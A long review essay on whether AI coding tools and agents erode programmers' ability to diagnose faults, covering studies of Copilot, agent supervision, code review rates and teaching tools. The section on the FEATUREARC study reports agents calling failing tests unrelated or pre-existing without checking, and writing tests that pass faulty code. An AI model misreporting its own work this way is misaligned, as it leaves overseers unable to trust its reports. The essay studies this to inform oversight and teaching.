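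The six people who repaired the fault after unrestricted use of AI had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations while building the website, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. They chose to ask, so they may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. Everyone attempted the repair in code they had just produced, so the experiment didn't test whether they could find a missing `await` in someone else's program a month later.

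None of these experiments, including Sankaranarayanan's, varied who saw the errors while the AI was available. A direct experiment would give all participants the same coding agent. Half of them, chosen at random, would have to name the cause of each failed test before the agent continued. For the others, the agent would repair the fault immediately. Both groups would later debug an unfamiliar program without AI.

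## What Copilot users and agent supervisors do with errors

Observational studies look at people using AI tools more or less as they normally would. Researchers can see who reads an error message, who passes it to the AI and who never looks at it, but they usually can't tell what the tools cause.

### Checking Copilot's suggestions

Early versions of GitHub Copilot suggested code without running it, so the programmer still had to compile the program, read any errors and decide whether the result was right. In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) observed 19 students using Copilot for the first time, near the end of a first C++ course. The students had 30 minutes to write a program that counts the mines around each empty square of a Minesweeper board. One of them accepted several suggestions while acting and talking as though Copilot would also check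 whether the program was correct. The course had used an autograder all semester, so the student may have expected Copilot to mark code too.

Thirteen students accepted a suggestion at least once and then deleted it without changing anything, probably because they hadn't read it properly. Some fell into a pattern that Prather and colleagues call drifting. They accepted a suggestion, adapted it, deleted it and moved on to the next one without getting closer to a solution. These students had plenty of faults to fix, but the faults were in code they hadn't planned, and fixing one could still leave them with an approach that would never work. Several students also said they had learned something from a suggestion, such as how to use two-dimensional arrays, which the course had not yet covered, but nobody tested whether they could use them later.

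Experienced programmers had some of the same trouble. In a 2022 study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, summarised by Prather and colleagues, 19 of 24 people preferred Copilot to ordinary code completion although it didn't save them time. Some found its code hard to understand, and starter code could lead them into a "debugging rabbithole". In 2023, Barke and colleagues distinguished two ways of working with Copilot. In "acceleration", the programmer already knows what she wants to write, so she can compare the suggestion with her own plan before she runs anything. In "exploration", she isn't sure how to write the code, so she has no plan to compare the suggestion with and may find out that it's wrong only when a verifier reports an error.

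Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, gave 21 beginners both Copilot and ChatGPT and tracked their eye movements. The students had to write a program that decides whether a list contains more positive or more negative numbers. Twenty of them finished within the 35 minutes allowed, but ten had difficulties such as solving the wrong problem or sticking with a bad solution because it looked nearly finished.

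These ten accepted about 33 per cent of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 25 per cent for the other eleven. (The paper gives 34.1 and 24.5 per cent, apparently because it counts one struggling student in the wrong group.) With so few students, the difference could be due to chance, and four of the ten accepted a smaller share than the other group's average. Students with lower course grades had more difficulties, and they might have struggled without AI too. A study of students solving the same problem before these tools existed found five of the eight kinds of difficulty.

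### Who carries the error message

When these students used ChatGPT, they had to paste in the error themselves. Their professor had shown them how to use it to understand error messages, but they didn't always know what to ask. One student deleted the `if` from an `else if` but left the condition. The compiler reported a missing semicolon, which was not the real problem. The student pasted only the error message into ChatGPT and got unhelpful advice about where to put a semicolon. After the student pasted in the code as well, ChatGPT explained the fault and fixed it.

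Another student added a missing brace at the line named in the compiler's message, which was the wrong place. The program then compiled but failed every test. ChatGPT explained the logic error, and the student read the explanation carefully but couldn't act on it. The student eventually changed the code to match ChatGPT's solution and passed, and later said ChatGPT had "helped me validate my initial problem solving". A third student had to ask the researcher "How does a loop stop?" about generated code, but still passed every test. The autograder gave these students the same result as students who had understood their programs.

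Carrying errors to the AI was also common outside the classroom. Anthropic (2025) analysed 500,000 coding conversations from one week in April 2025, half with the chat assistant Claude.ai and half with the coding agent Claude Code. An automated tool sorted them by how the user and Claude divided the work:

| Pattern | Claude.ai | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| "Feedback loop": Claude does the task and the user checks it, for example by sending errors back | 21.3% | 35.8% |
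| "Directive": Claude does the task with little further input | 27.5% | 43.8% |

Users sent feedback more often to the agent even though it could run the code itself. Perhaps they gave it larger jobs, or noticed faults it couldn't detect, such as a button in the wrong place. The feedback category also covers more than error messages, and someone who pastes an error into a chat window may not have read it. Conversations aimed mainly at learning were much less common with the agent. Anthropic doubted that the feedback loop would last, because more capable agents would probably need less input from the user.

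Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over those months, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. Each user request led to about ten agent actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and some led to more than a hundred. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

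The agent may have met just as many errors despite the fall in fixing, because each session got only one label. A session spent building a website counts as building even if the agent repaired ten failed tests along the way. The user wouldn't have brought those failures to the agent, because the agent had caused and found them itself.

When a session ran into trouble, novices at the task gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. An error message is of little use to someone who can't tell what should have happened. But the comparison is partly circular, because an automated rater judged each user's expertise from the same conversation, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. People whose sessions went badly may therefore have looked less expert.

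Users of coding agents still report many failures. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions, users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7 per cent of turns, often with a correction or a failure report, and interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent. But a failure report doesn't have to include a diagnosis, and "it still doesn't work" may be enough for the agent to find the fault. Reports may also become rarer, since stronger agents needed fewer corrections in *SWE-Together* (2026), which used simulated users. If real users behave the same way, they will see fewer errors as agents improve, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that a strong agent couldn't fix. Beginners would then no longer see most of the easy errors they could have diagnosed themselves.

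People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the same research, the use of automatic approval rises from 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among experienced ones, and interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. That probably saves a lot of time, but it means they see an error only if it looks serious enough to stop for.

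### Waiting while the agent works

The 19 developers in the study by Park and colleagues worked for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then drew diagrams of how they supervised their agents. The researchers also analysed 102 threads, containing nearly 13,000 comments, from three Reddit forums for developers.

In Sheridan's older framework, a supervisor monitors the machine while it runs. Ignoring an autopilot or an industrial robot is unsafe because a mistake may do damage straight away. With a coding agent, the developer can usually deal with mistakes at the end by rejecting the change. The developers therefore drew Wait as a separate stage, and some used that time to plan the next task or supervise another agent.

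Whether a developer monitors the agent or waits for it to finish affects what she can learn, because most feedback from compilers, type checkers and tests arrives while the agent is running. A developer who waits may still supervise well, but she misses failures she could have tried to diagnose.

In the Review stage, which follows waiting or monitoring, developers read the changes, run tests or try out the new feature. Sheridan treats this stage as part of monitoring. One developer first checked how many tests passed, then used the feature by hand and tried to break it. How people review probably affects what they understand, as suggested by the comparison between students who accepted edits file by file and those who accepted them automatically.

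Developers who find a fault during Review can send the agent back to work or repair the code themselves. "I just tell it there's a bug, and it usually fixes it," one said. That developer knows the code fails but leaves the diagnosis to the agent. Developers who repaired code themselves often did so because the change was small and typing a prompt would have taken longer. They mostly understood these faults already, so repairing them gave little practice in diagnosis. Exceptions included a Reddit user who still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand because it forced them to understand what the agent was building.

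People discussing agents also seem to write little about repairing code by hand. Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision in the first 30 threads they read. Of these, 366 concerned reviewing and only 40 concerned fixing code by hand. The counts measure what people write about, which may differ from what they do. A thread about review methods will get more replies than one about correcting a typo. The researchers also chose the threads with the most material on supervision, so careless users are probably missing.

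Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, eight of them software engineers. Most reviewed the agent's work only after it finished, and some followed the steps more closely when a task was risky or unclear. They complained that agents reported errors but rarely explained the causes. The logs showed symptoms, such as a failed command, without connecting them to the earlier decision that had led to the failure, so users had to work out the connection by further debugging.

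So people still have to do some of the diagnosis, and it may be harder than before. Someone who has just written `nap` remembers what she was trying to do, but someone who opens an agent's log an hour later has to work out what the agent was trying to do as well as what went wrong. Several of the people interviewed didn't trust the agent's own summary. A developer who manages it may learn a great deal, but the same users said that they rarely kept their debugging strategies from one task to the next. Yan and colleagues held the interviews to guide the design of a tool for inspecting logs, so they asked mainly about difficulties and may have heard less about sessions that went smoothly.

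### Lessons written down for the agent

Park and colleagues' Reddit material shows that developers approach Update Assets, the stage that replaced Sheridan's Learn, in different ways, some of which require more understanding than others.

One developer got tired of writing the same review comments and built a linter, a program that scans code for particular faults, to catch the problem automatically. To write a check for a missing `await`, a developer has to know which calls need one and how to recognise them in code, so she has to understand the fault at least as well as someone who fixes it once.

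Another developer kept a file called MISTAKES.md and instructed the agent to record every mistake there. If the agent forgot an `await`, it would also write down the lesson. The developer might learn a good deal about the project's errors by reading the file, but the arrangement works just as well if nobody reads it.

Some developers used hooks, small programs that run automatically at a set point in the agent's work. One hook ran the most relevant test after each edit and sent any failure back to the agent, so that it could fix the fault before building on it. This is a sensible way to get better code, but it also means that developers no longer have to pass error messages to the AI and have no particular reason to see them.

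This doesn't mean supervisors have stopped learning. Park and colleagues asked people to draw how they supervised an agent, and someone can learn without thinking of learning as a stage of supervision. The researchers also showed them Sheridan's diagram first, which may have influenced the drawings. They didn't measure anyone's skill, and they list how skill develops over time as a subject for later research.

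Some developers deliberately tried to keep understanding the code. One liked to read it and talk with the model while the model worked. Another occasionally rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". A third read the agent's reasoning partly to learn how to direct it better next time, which would improve their prompts more than their programming. The first two habits mainly help developers understand a particular project's code, though rewriting a function also gives some practice in writing and debugging. None of these habits was necessary to finish the task, so developers may drop them first when a deadline is close.

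### What a passing run is worth

A developer who waits until the end often looks at the test results first. How useful those results are depends on whether the tests would have failed if the code had been wrong. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents worked through 73 tasks that each extended one feature in several stages. In one example, an agent first adds a function that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for uploading files.

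At each stage, an agent could write and run its own tests. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the new behaviour, but didn't tell the agent the results. The agents ended 73.8 per cent of stages with a passing test of their own:

| How the stage ended | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test failed | 45.2% |
| Agent's last test passed, after a correct earlier stage | 71.3% |
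| Agent's last test passed, after a faulty earlier stage | 24.5% |

Someone who knew only that the agent's tests had passed could therefore be only slightly more confident that the code was correct than someone who knew nothing about them. The agents' own tests passed at the end of about 77 per cent of the correct stages, but also about 70 per cent of the faulty ones. A useful test would pass in nearly all the correct cases and few of the faulty ones. Code from Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, passed the hidden tests 68.6 per cent of the time when the agent's own last test had passed and 68.1 per cent when it had failed.

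Many of the agents' tests checked the right thing but expected the wrong answer. An agent that misreads a requirement can make the same mistake in the code and the test, so the test passes. For example, if it misreads the requirement for `nap` as only having to finish, it will write the weak test that passes without the `await`. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The specification plainly stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong in 34 of these stages, and in the other 26 that behaviour followed from the specification or the existing code. Someone who read the specification and the test side by side would have had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

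A failing test didn't help much either, because the agents usually dismissed it. They ended 367 stages with a failure, and in 321 of these they said the failure was unrelated to their work or had been there before. They had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of the 321. A supervisor who reads such a message is therefore usually reading an untested diagnosis. She can check it in a minute or two by running the test on the old code, but she has to think of doing so.

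These figures come from long and difficult tasks, and a pass will often mean more in everyday work. On easy tasks, most passing runs will accompany correct code because most of the code is correct. About 18 per cent of the failures came from hidden tests that wouldn't compile with the agent's code, often because of a missing function or a wrong type. Such a fault would tend to show up as soon as another part of the program used the code. Wang and colleagues also studied tests that the agents chose for themselves. A test that a person wrote beforehand, from her own understanding of the task, is less likely to contain the agent's misunderstanding.

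An outside check can help even when it gives little detail. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous ones. The agents completed 51 per cent of the chains when left alone. They completed 59 per cent when, after each failed request, they were told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair the code. The models were poor at checking the code themselves. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53 per cent of the time.

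More specific feedback helped more. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. A full diagnosis might have helped further, but Cuadron and Gupta didn't try one. The messages came from hidden tests that already contained the right answer. A human overseer has no such tests, so she would have to find the fault before reporting it.

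### More testing and no more reverts

Two large studies of developers at work give a more reassuring picture. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after they began working with agents. The worry was automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention when a machine does the work. Awan compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity, using a method called difference in differences:

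effect of agents = change among agent users − change among the comparison group

If agent users and the comparison group both went from ten comments per review to seven, the estimated effect would be −3 − (−3) = 0, because something other than agents must have caused the fall in both groups.

Agent users' code reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but so did the comparison group's. Agent users improved slightly more than that group on all three testing measures. They also wrote descriptions of their changes that were 76.8 per cent longer, by far the largest effect. Awan found no evidence that developers put in less productive effort.

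This is good evidence against the idea that developers stop bothering with tests when they adopt agents. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because developers in the comparison group may have used chat assistants, autocomplete, or agents that left no trace in the project. If AI of any kind made people review less carefully, the effect would appear in both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove it.

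The results also don't show whether the developers became better or worse at programming. Agents readily write tests and long descriptions, so both can increase without the developer doing or understanding any more than before. Even a conscientious developer who asks for extra tests may not be able to explain why one fails. A measure of skill would have to separate what she can do alone from what she produces with the agent.

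*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a similarly mixed account of review in public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Changes with signs of AI use were less likely to get a formal review from another person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the changes, so it may come mainly from a few very productive people. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share of changes that got a human review fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

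*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written.

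| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change already in the product, fell slightly. It should have risen if the extra code had been bad. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

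Human review fell more because of volume than because reviewers distrusted or neglected AI-written code in particular. The number of pull requests at the company about tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more comments. This fits Awan's finding that review became less thorough for everyone.

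But developers also learn from review. A junior developer who forgets an `await` may get an explanation from a colleague who spots it, and the colleague gets practice at spotting such mistakes. The share of changes with a written human comment fell by nearly half while output doubled, so developers may have had about as many of these exchanges in total, but fewer per change. He and colleagues didn't examine what the comments said or whether anyone learned from them.

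A low revert rate is even weaker evidence of skill. A team can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, and people were looking at a smaller share of the code. Teams also often fix a fault with another change instead of reverting, and some faults take months to appear. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

Even a perfect count of faults would measure the combined work of developers, agents and automated reviewers. If agents improve while developers get worse at diagnosing faults, reverts could keep falling for years, because most changes would be correct regardless of who approved them.

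## Tools and exercises meant to make the feedback teach

Sankaranarayanan's participants who had to explain the AI's code before using it were much better at repairing a missing `await`. Other researchers and companies have also tried to get people to diagnose faults themselves, for example by hiding the code, breaking it on purpose or asking questions about it. Few of them tested what people could do afterwards without the AI. Most measured whether people dealt with the fault at hand or liked the tool.

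### Making people work for the code

Many of these tools add friction, a step that slows people down before they can use generated code. *Flowcode* (2026) describes a programming environment for creative computing students, who tended to skip the explanations to get to the code. Its designers then showed the explanations one step at a time and removed the button for copying code. Eight of nine users clicked through the steps, and one said that without the button they read the code "line by line". However, clicking through the steps is only weak evidence that users read the explanations, and even weaker evidence that they learned from them.

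*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways to slow users down and make them think about code the AI had written. One reason for the study was an earlier experiment in which beginners who let the AI solve whole tasks were later worse at coding without it.

| Technique | What the learner does | A complaint from students |
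|---|---|---|
| Guided write-over | Types over the generated code while reading explanations of each part | Tedious |
| Code puzzle | Puts scrambled lines back in order | Mentally exhausting |
| Verify and review | Finds and fixes three or four errors that the AI has added | The errors were confusing |
| Interactive pseudocode | Turns an outline of the solution into code | Felt like following instructions |
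| Explain before usage | Answers questions about parts of the code | The questions were superficial |
| Lead and reveal | Works out what each step should do before seeing its code | Involved guessing the AI's approach |
| Trace and predict | Steps through the code and predicts the values of variables | Slow, with no way to skip |

In the first study, 82 students from a data structures course each used one technique or just got the code with an explanation. They worked through four tasks with the AI, then solved two similar problems without it. Students who just got the code averaged 31.5 per cent on the two problems, compared with 58.3 per cent for lead and reveal and 54.1 per cent for both the code puzzle and trace and predict. The gaps are large, but each group had only ten or eleven people, and even the largest gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.058, before allowing for the seven comparisons).

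The second study didn't confirm them. Each of 42 students used improved versions of lead and reveal and trace and predict, as well as the plain version, on different topics. They then filled in missing lines of code without AI:

| | Average score without AI | Average time with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Code and explanation only | 57.6% | 7.8 minutes |
| Lead and reveal | 55.0% | 14.3 minutes |
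| Trace and predict | 64.3% | 20.9 minutes |

The differences in scores were again not significant (*p* = 0.150), and lead and reveal fell from first place to last. The techniques and the test had both changed, but the most likely explanation is that chance strongly affected the first ranking. Students spent two or three times as long on the code without a clear gain in skill.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues still favour lead and reveal, partly because students' confidence in their ability matched their scores better after using it. This matters because an overseer who knows what she doesn't understand can at least ask for help. But the correlation between confidence and scores was only 0.26, against 0.16 for the plain version, and they report no significance test of the difference.

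Sankaranarayanan got a much clearer result with a stricter rule. An AI judge scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and an explanation had to describe cause and effect to pass with a 3 or higher. After a failed attempt, the participant got two or three guiding questions but not the answer. On average, participants had to pass this check 6.6 times while building their websites and needed 2.4 attempts each time. In 62 per cent of the rejected attempts, they had only repeated the prompt or variable names.

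The strictness may have helped, since students using "explain before usage" were given the correct answer after three failed attempts. But the tests also differed. Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked students to write or complete other programs, while Sankaranarayanan's participants repaired their own and may therefore have gained code comprehension more than skill. Sankaranarayanan also can't rule out that slowing people down helped by itself, whatever they had to write.

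Friction may be better at preventing a loss of skill than at producing a gain. Participants who had to explain the AI's code repaired the fault about as often as those who had worked without AI. Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who had used ordinary AI did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it, but students whose AI had safeguards for learning did not.

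### Bugs put there on purpose

A failed test doesn't necessarily make people look at the code. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied more than 900 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students saw examples of a function's inputs and outputs and had to describe the function to a chat assistant, which wrote the code. They could run hidden tests and read the code but not edit it.

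The researchers analysed 174 students' accounts of what they did when the code was wrong. Students most often said they clarified their request or went back to the problem description. Fewer mentioned studying the failed tests or tracing the code, and some said they pasted the test results into the next prompt and let the assistant fix the fault. These accounts may differ from what the students actually did.

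Clarifying the request was often sensible, because between 63 and 94 per cent of unsuccessful first prompts, depending on the task, left out the function's return type. The students practised describing a program precisely, which is useful to someone directing an agent, but they could finish without diagnosing anything in the code.

The researchers suggested planting bugs for students to find and fix by hand, and mostly the same team tried this in the same course a year later. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 students used a version that let them edit the code. Whenever the assistant wrote a correct program, the system added a small bug, such as counting each item twice, and checked that the program still ran but failed a test. Students knew that the AI was likely to make mistakes, but not which ones were deliberate. Asking for new code usually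 produced another bug, so students generally had to fix the last one themselves.

The table compares what students did after the first faulty program in each session:

| | The AI's own fault | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the prompt first | 52% | 31% |
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Got working code, if they edited first | 63% | 92% |
| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

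Students edited the code more when it contained planted bugs, but their higher success rate is weak evidence of learning. Each bug was planted in a correct program, so it was usually easier to fix than a fault that came from a misunderstood request. A student who sees a count of six where the test expects three may change `count += 2` to `count++` without learning much.

About 64 per cent of students agreed that they understood their own code better than the AI's, although 52 per cent found it easy to locate and fix the bugs. Many said the exercise gave them practice in reading and debugging code, and one valued errors they would "maybe not encounter coding by myself". But students had been asked what benefits they believed the exercise offered, which invited favourable answers. Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group without planted bugs and no later test, and they recommend testing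 students before and after the exercise.

A later test could well show a benefit. When McLaren and colleagues gave pupils incorrect solutions to decimal problems, the advantage appeared on a delayed test. The number of errors probably matters too. In a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students who had to find three or four errors in a program reported more frustration than students who were simply given the code.

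The planted bugs were also mostly small slips. Coding agents often misread a requirement and then write a test with the same mistake, as in the experiments by Wang, Wu and colleagues. To practise catching such errors, students would need well-written programs that solve the wrong problem without failing any tests.

### Finding the fault for the learner

Some tools guide people through an error instead. *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (Kurniawan, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeHinter, which helps beginners with semantic errors, where a program runs but does the wrong thing. If a student runs the tests and one fails, the tool can highlight up to three suspicious lines, suggest variables to print, or offer three possible corrections, only one of which is right.

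Ten students tried CodeHinter on one faulty program and an earlier version of the tool on another. All ten found the test button helpful, and the highlighting was the most popular of the other aids. But research cited by Kurniawan and colleagues found that beginners can generally fix a bug once they have found it, so finding bugs is the skill they most need to practise, and the highlighting does it for them.

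The tool wouldn't always find the fault, though. It chooses lines by comparing which ones run in failing and passing tests. Both lines of `nap` run every time, so the comparison couldn't distinguish them, and the student would still have to work out what `trio.sleep(seconds)` does without `await`.

CodeHinter is meant to keep students from relying on finished solutions, but it has a button that provides one. The researchers encouraged students to use it only if they were still stuck after 15 minutes. Six of the ten students in the pilot clicked it, some perhaps to check their own answers. The pilot measured how students used the tool and what they thought of it, so it doesn't show whether anyone became better at debugging.

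People supervising coding agents have a different problem, because the evidence is hard to find in a long log. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) built a system that turns this log, or execution trace, into an explanation. It first extracts details such as error messages and the number of attempts. A language model then assigns the failure to one of five categories, such as misunderstanding the task or running out of attempts. The system uses this information to produce a diagram of the agent's steps, an account of the root cause and how it led to the failure, and suggested fixes.

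For `nap`, the raw trace might contain an edit, a failed assertion, a warning, another edit and a pass. A good explanation would connect these events by saying that the agent called `trio.sleep` without `await`, so Python created a sleep that never ran, no time passed and the test failed. Yan and colleagues' interviewees said agents' logs lacked this kind of connection.

Joshi tested the system with ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs. Each person saw three failed runs, one in each format:

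| | Raw trace | Trace and a chatbot's explanation | Joshi's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Other people's accuracy | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Developers' time to understand | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |

This tests understanding rather than learning, because people answered with the explanation in front of them and could partly read the cause from it. To test learning, Joshi would have had to give them a new raw trace afterwards and see whether they had become better at reading one.

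The explanations might not have taught much programming anyway. In 18 of the 32 failures that Joshi collected, the agent had run out of attempts, and the experiment had limited some runs to one or two. Advice to allow more attempts helps a developer manage an agent but doesn't explain the code. Joshi's breakdown of the failures may also be unreliable, since it counts one planning failure among the 32 in one place and puts planning failures at 43.8 per cent in another.

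### Learning modes in coding agents

Some commercial agents already have settings for people who want to learn. Anthropic's *output styles* describes two such settings in Claude Code. In the Explanatory style, the agent does the task as usual and adds short notes explaining its choices. In the Learning style, it also leaves a few lines for the user to write, marks the place with `TODO(human)`, explains what to consider, and waits. When the user finishes, it comments on the code and continues.

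The Learning style gives users practice in writing code and making design decisions, such as how a program should handle errors. The agent still does the routine work, which would probably include adding a forgotten `await`, so users get little practice diagnosing errors unless the code they wrote themselves fails.

Anthropic gives no trial results for either style. The Explanatory style resembles the plain version in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiments, in which students got code with an explanation and didn't have to do anything with it. One student, who had hardly worked with the code, couldn't apply what the AI had written. An independent trial of the Learning style would need to assign people to it at random, then test them on new code without Claude.

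*Agentic Education* describes a course in which Claude Code teaches people to use Claude Code. The agent pauses between steps, because an AI teacher can otherwise produce more text than a learner can absorb, and it reduces its help over four stages. According to the guidance hypothesis, reducing help should make people less dependent on it. But the course teaches people to use the agent, and its evaluation relied on their ratings of their own ability.

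Agents could also make code easier to learn from without interrupting developers. Balepur and colleagues found that people understood their code better when the agent had written simpler code, and suggest training agents with readability measures. But the simpler code may have come from simpler tasks, so a proper test would vary the code's style while keeping the task the same.

### Pausing at the missing `await`

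A design aimed more directly at teaching diagnosis would stop the agent when a test fails. Suppose the agent has written `nap` without `await` and run the one-second test. The agent shows the developer the function and the failed assertion, but not its diagnosis or Python's warning. It asks her why `nap(1)` finished at once, and she has to answer before it shows its fix.

The agent's response would depend on her prediction:

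| Her prediction | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| "`trio.sleep` counts in milliseconds." | Runs `nap(1000)`, which also finishes at once |
| "It needs an `await`." | Asks what the line does without one |
| "The call creates a sleep, but nothing runs it." | Shows the repair and the passing test |
| "I don't know." | Shows the "never awaited" warning and asks again |

The second answer correctly fixes the code but doesn't yet show that she understands the fault, since she may just remember that Trio code often contains the word. Sankaranarayanan's AI judge rejected similar answers, which named a part of the code without explaining its effect. If she is still stuck after seeing the warning, the agent should explain the fault, because a beginner who has never heard of coroutines could keep guessing for a long time.

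After the repair, the agent could ask the developer whether the program will print "Rested" if another async function calls `nap(1)` without `await`. It won't, because calling `nap` without `await` doesn't run its body either. Someone who has only learned to put `await` before `trio.sleep` may get this wrong.

The tested design closest to predicting the cause of a failed test is Sankaranarayanan's, in which participants answered questions about code before anything had failed. In Trace and predict, participants also made predictions, but about the values of variables in working code. Neither study shows that predicting the cause of a failed test builds lasting skill. Showing that would require assessing participants later on an unfamiliar program, preferably with a different kind of bug.

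A written instruction to pause might not be enough. Anthropic notes that nothing enforces an output style and recommends hooks for behaviour that must happen every time. Some developers use hooks to send failed tests back to the agent, and a similar hook could delay the repair until the developer has answered.

The design also depends on the agent making mistakes. If it writes `await` correctly the first time, there is no failure to discuss, so the pauses for discussion will become rarer as agents improve. Planted bugs could replace some of the lost practice, but the agent should put them in a separate copy of the project, where they can't reach users.

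### The cost of pausing

Sankaranarayanan's participants spent a median of 14.2 minutes on their explanations, or roughly two minutes per explanation. If each prediction took as long, a developer would spend about 40 minutes a day on predictions with 20 failed tests, and about six minutes with three. The agent should therefore not pause for every mistyped name. It could ask only about errors that suggest a misunderstanding, although it would have to judge which ones do.

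The pause may also delay the work by longer than the developer takes to answer. If she has gone to a meeting, she could return an hour later to find the agent still waiting at the first failed test. The agent could instead finish the repair and save the broken version for her to diagnose later, but she has less reason to do that once the code works.

People may then switch the feature off. At first, 72 per cent of the participants who had to explain their code called the requirement annoying or an obstacle. Of those who later repaired the fault, 64 per cent said the requirement was the only reason they knew where to look. They saw this benefit because Sankaranarayanan took the AI away the same day. A developer at work is interrupted immediately but may not need the skill for months.

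Other users had similar complaints. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' second study, 15 of the 42 students were reluctant to use trace and predict, mainly because it was slow. A CodeHinter user expected to need the hints only when desperate and short of time, and said "in that situation I wouldn't want to be quizzed with possible solutions". Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment finished sooner with the agent that left them understanding less, so a tool's popularity with users is a poor measure of how much they learn from it.

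Claude Code users can leave the Learning style with a single command. Sankaranarayanan's participants could not opt out, because the software reversed even direct edits made to get around the requirement. An employer could impose a similar requirement, but developers could satisfy it without doing the thinking, for example by asking a second chat assistant to write their explanations.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest letting people choose the kind of friction they prefer. That would probably reduce the annoyance, but the people who choose to keep the friction may be those who would have asked questions anyway. As a compromise, a tool could pause only while a developer is new to a library, and let her skip any question when she is in a hurry.

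## Whether enough people will be able to check AI-written code

A developer who turns off a tool that makes her explain failed tests probably loses little that week, but the harm may come years later, when an agent and its tests both miss a fault and nobody on the team can find it. How often that happens will depend on how many people can find such faults and how many such people companies need.

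### An argument from 1983

The worry about a shortage of overseers rests on four claims:

1. Compilers, type checkers and tests miss some faults, so somebody has to find these without their help.
2. People have acquired that ability partly through junior work, such as fixing small bugs and writing routine code.
3. Coding agents now do much of that work.
4. If newcomers get no equivalent practice, fewer of them will learn to find the faults that verifiers miss.

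The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a general version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about people who run industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than the routine work did, because something unusual has gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run the process by hand, and later generations would not have this experience. Most senior programmers today are like those first operators, because they learned to program before agents existed.

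The comparison is limited because a plant operator may have minutes to prevent an accident, whereas a developer can usually reject a change and think about it overnight.

There is good evidence that verifiers miss faults. In the experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the code failed the hidden tests in nearly half of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing. A faulty version of the `nap` function can pass its checks too. If an agent writes `time.sleep(seconds)`, Python's ordinary sleep, instead of `await trio.sleep(seconds)`, the function waits for the right length of time, mypy accepts it and the one-second test passes. But every other task in the program freezes while it waits. Some linters look for this mistake, but a team without one needs a person who knows what an async function is for.

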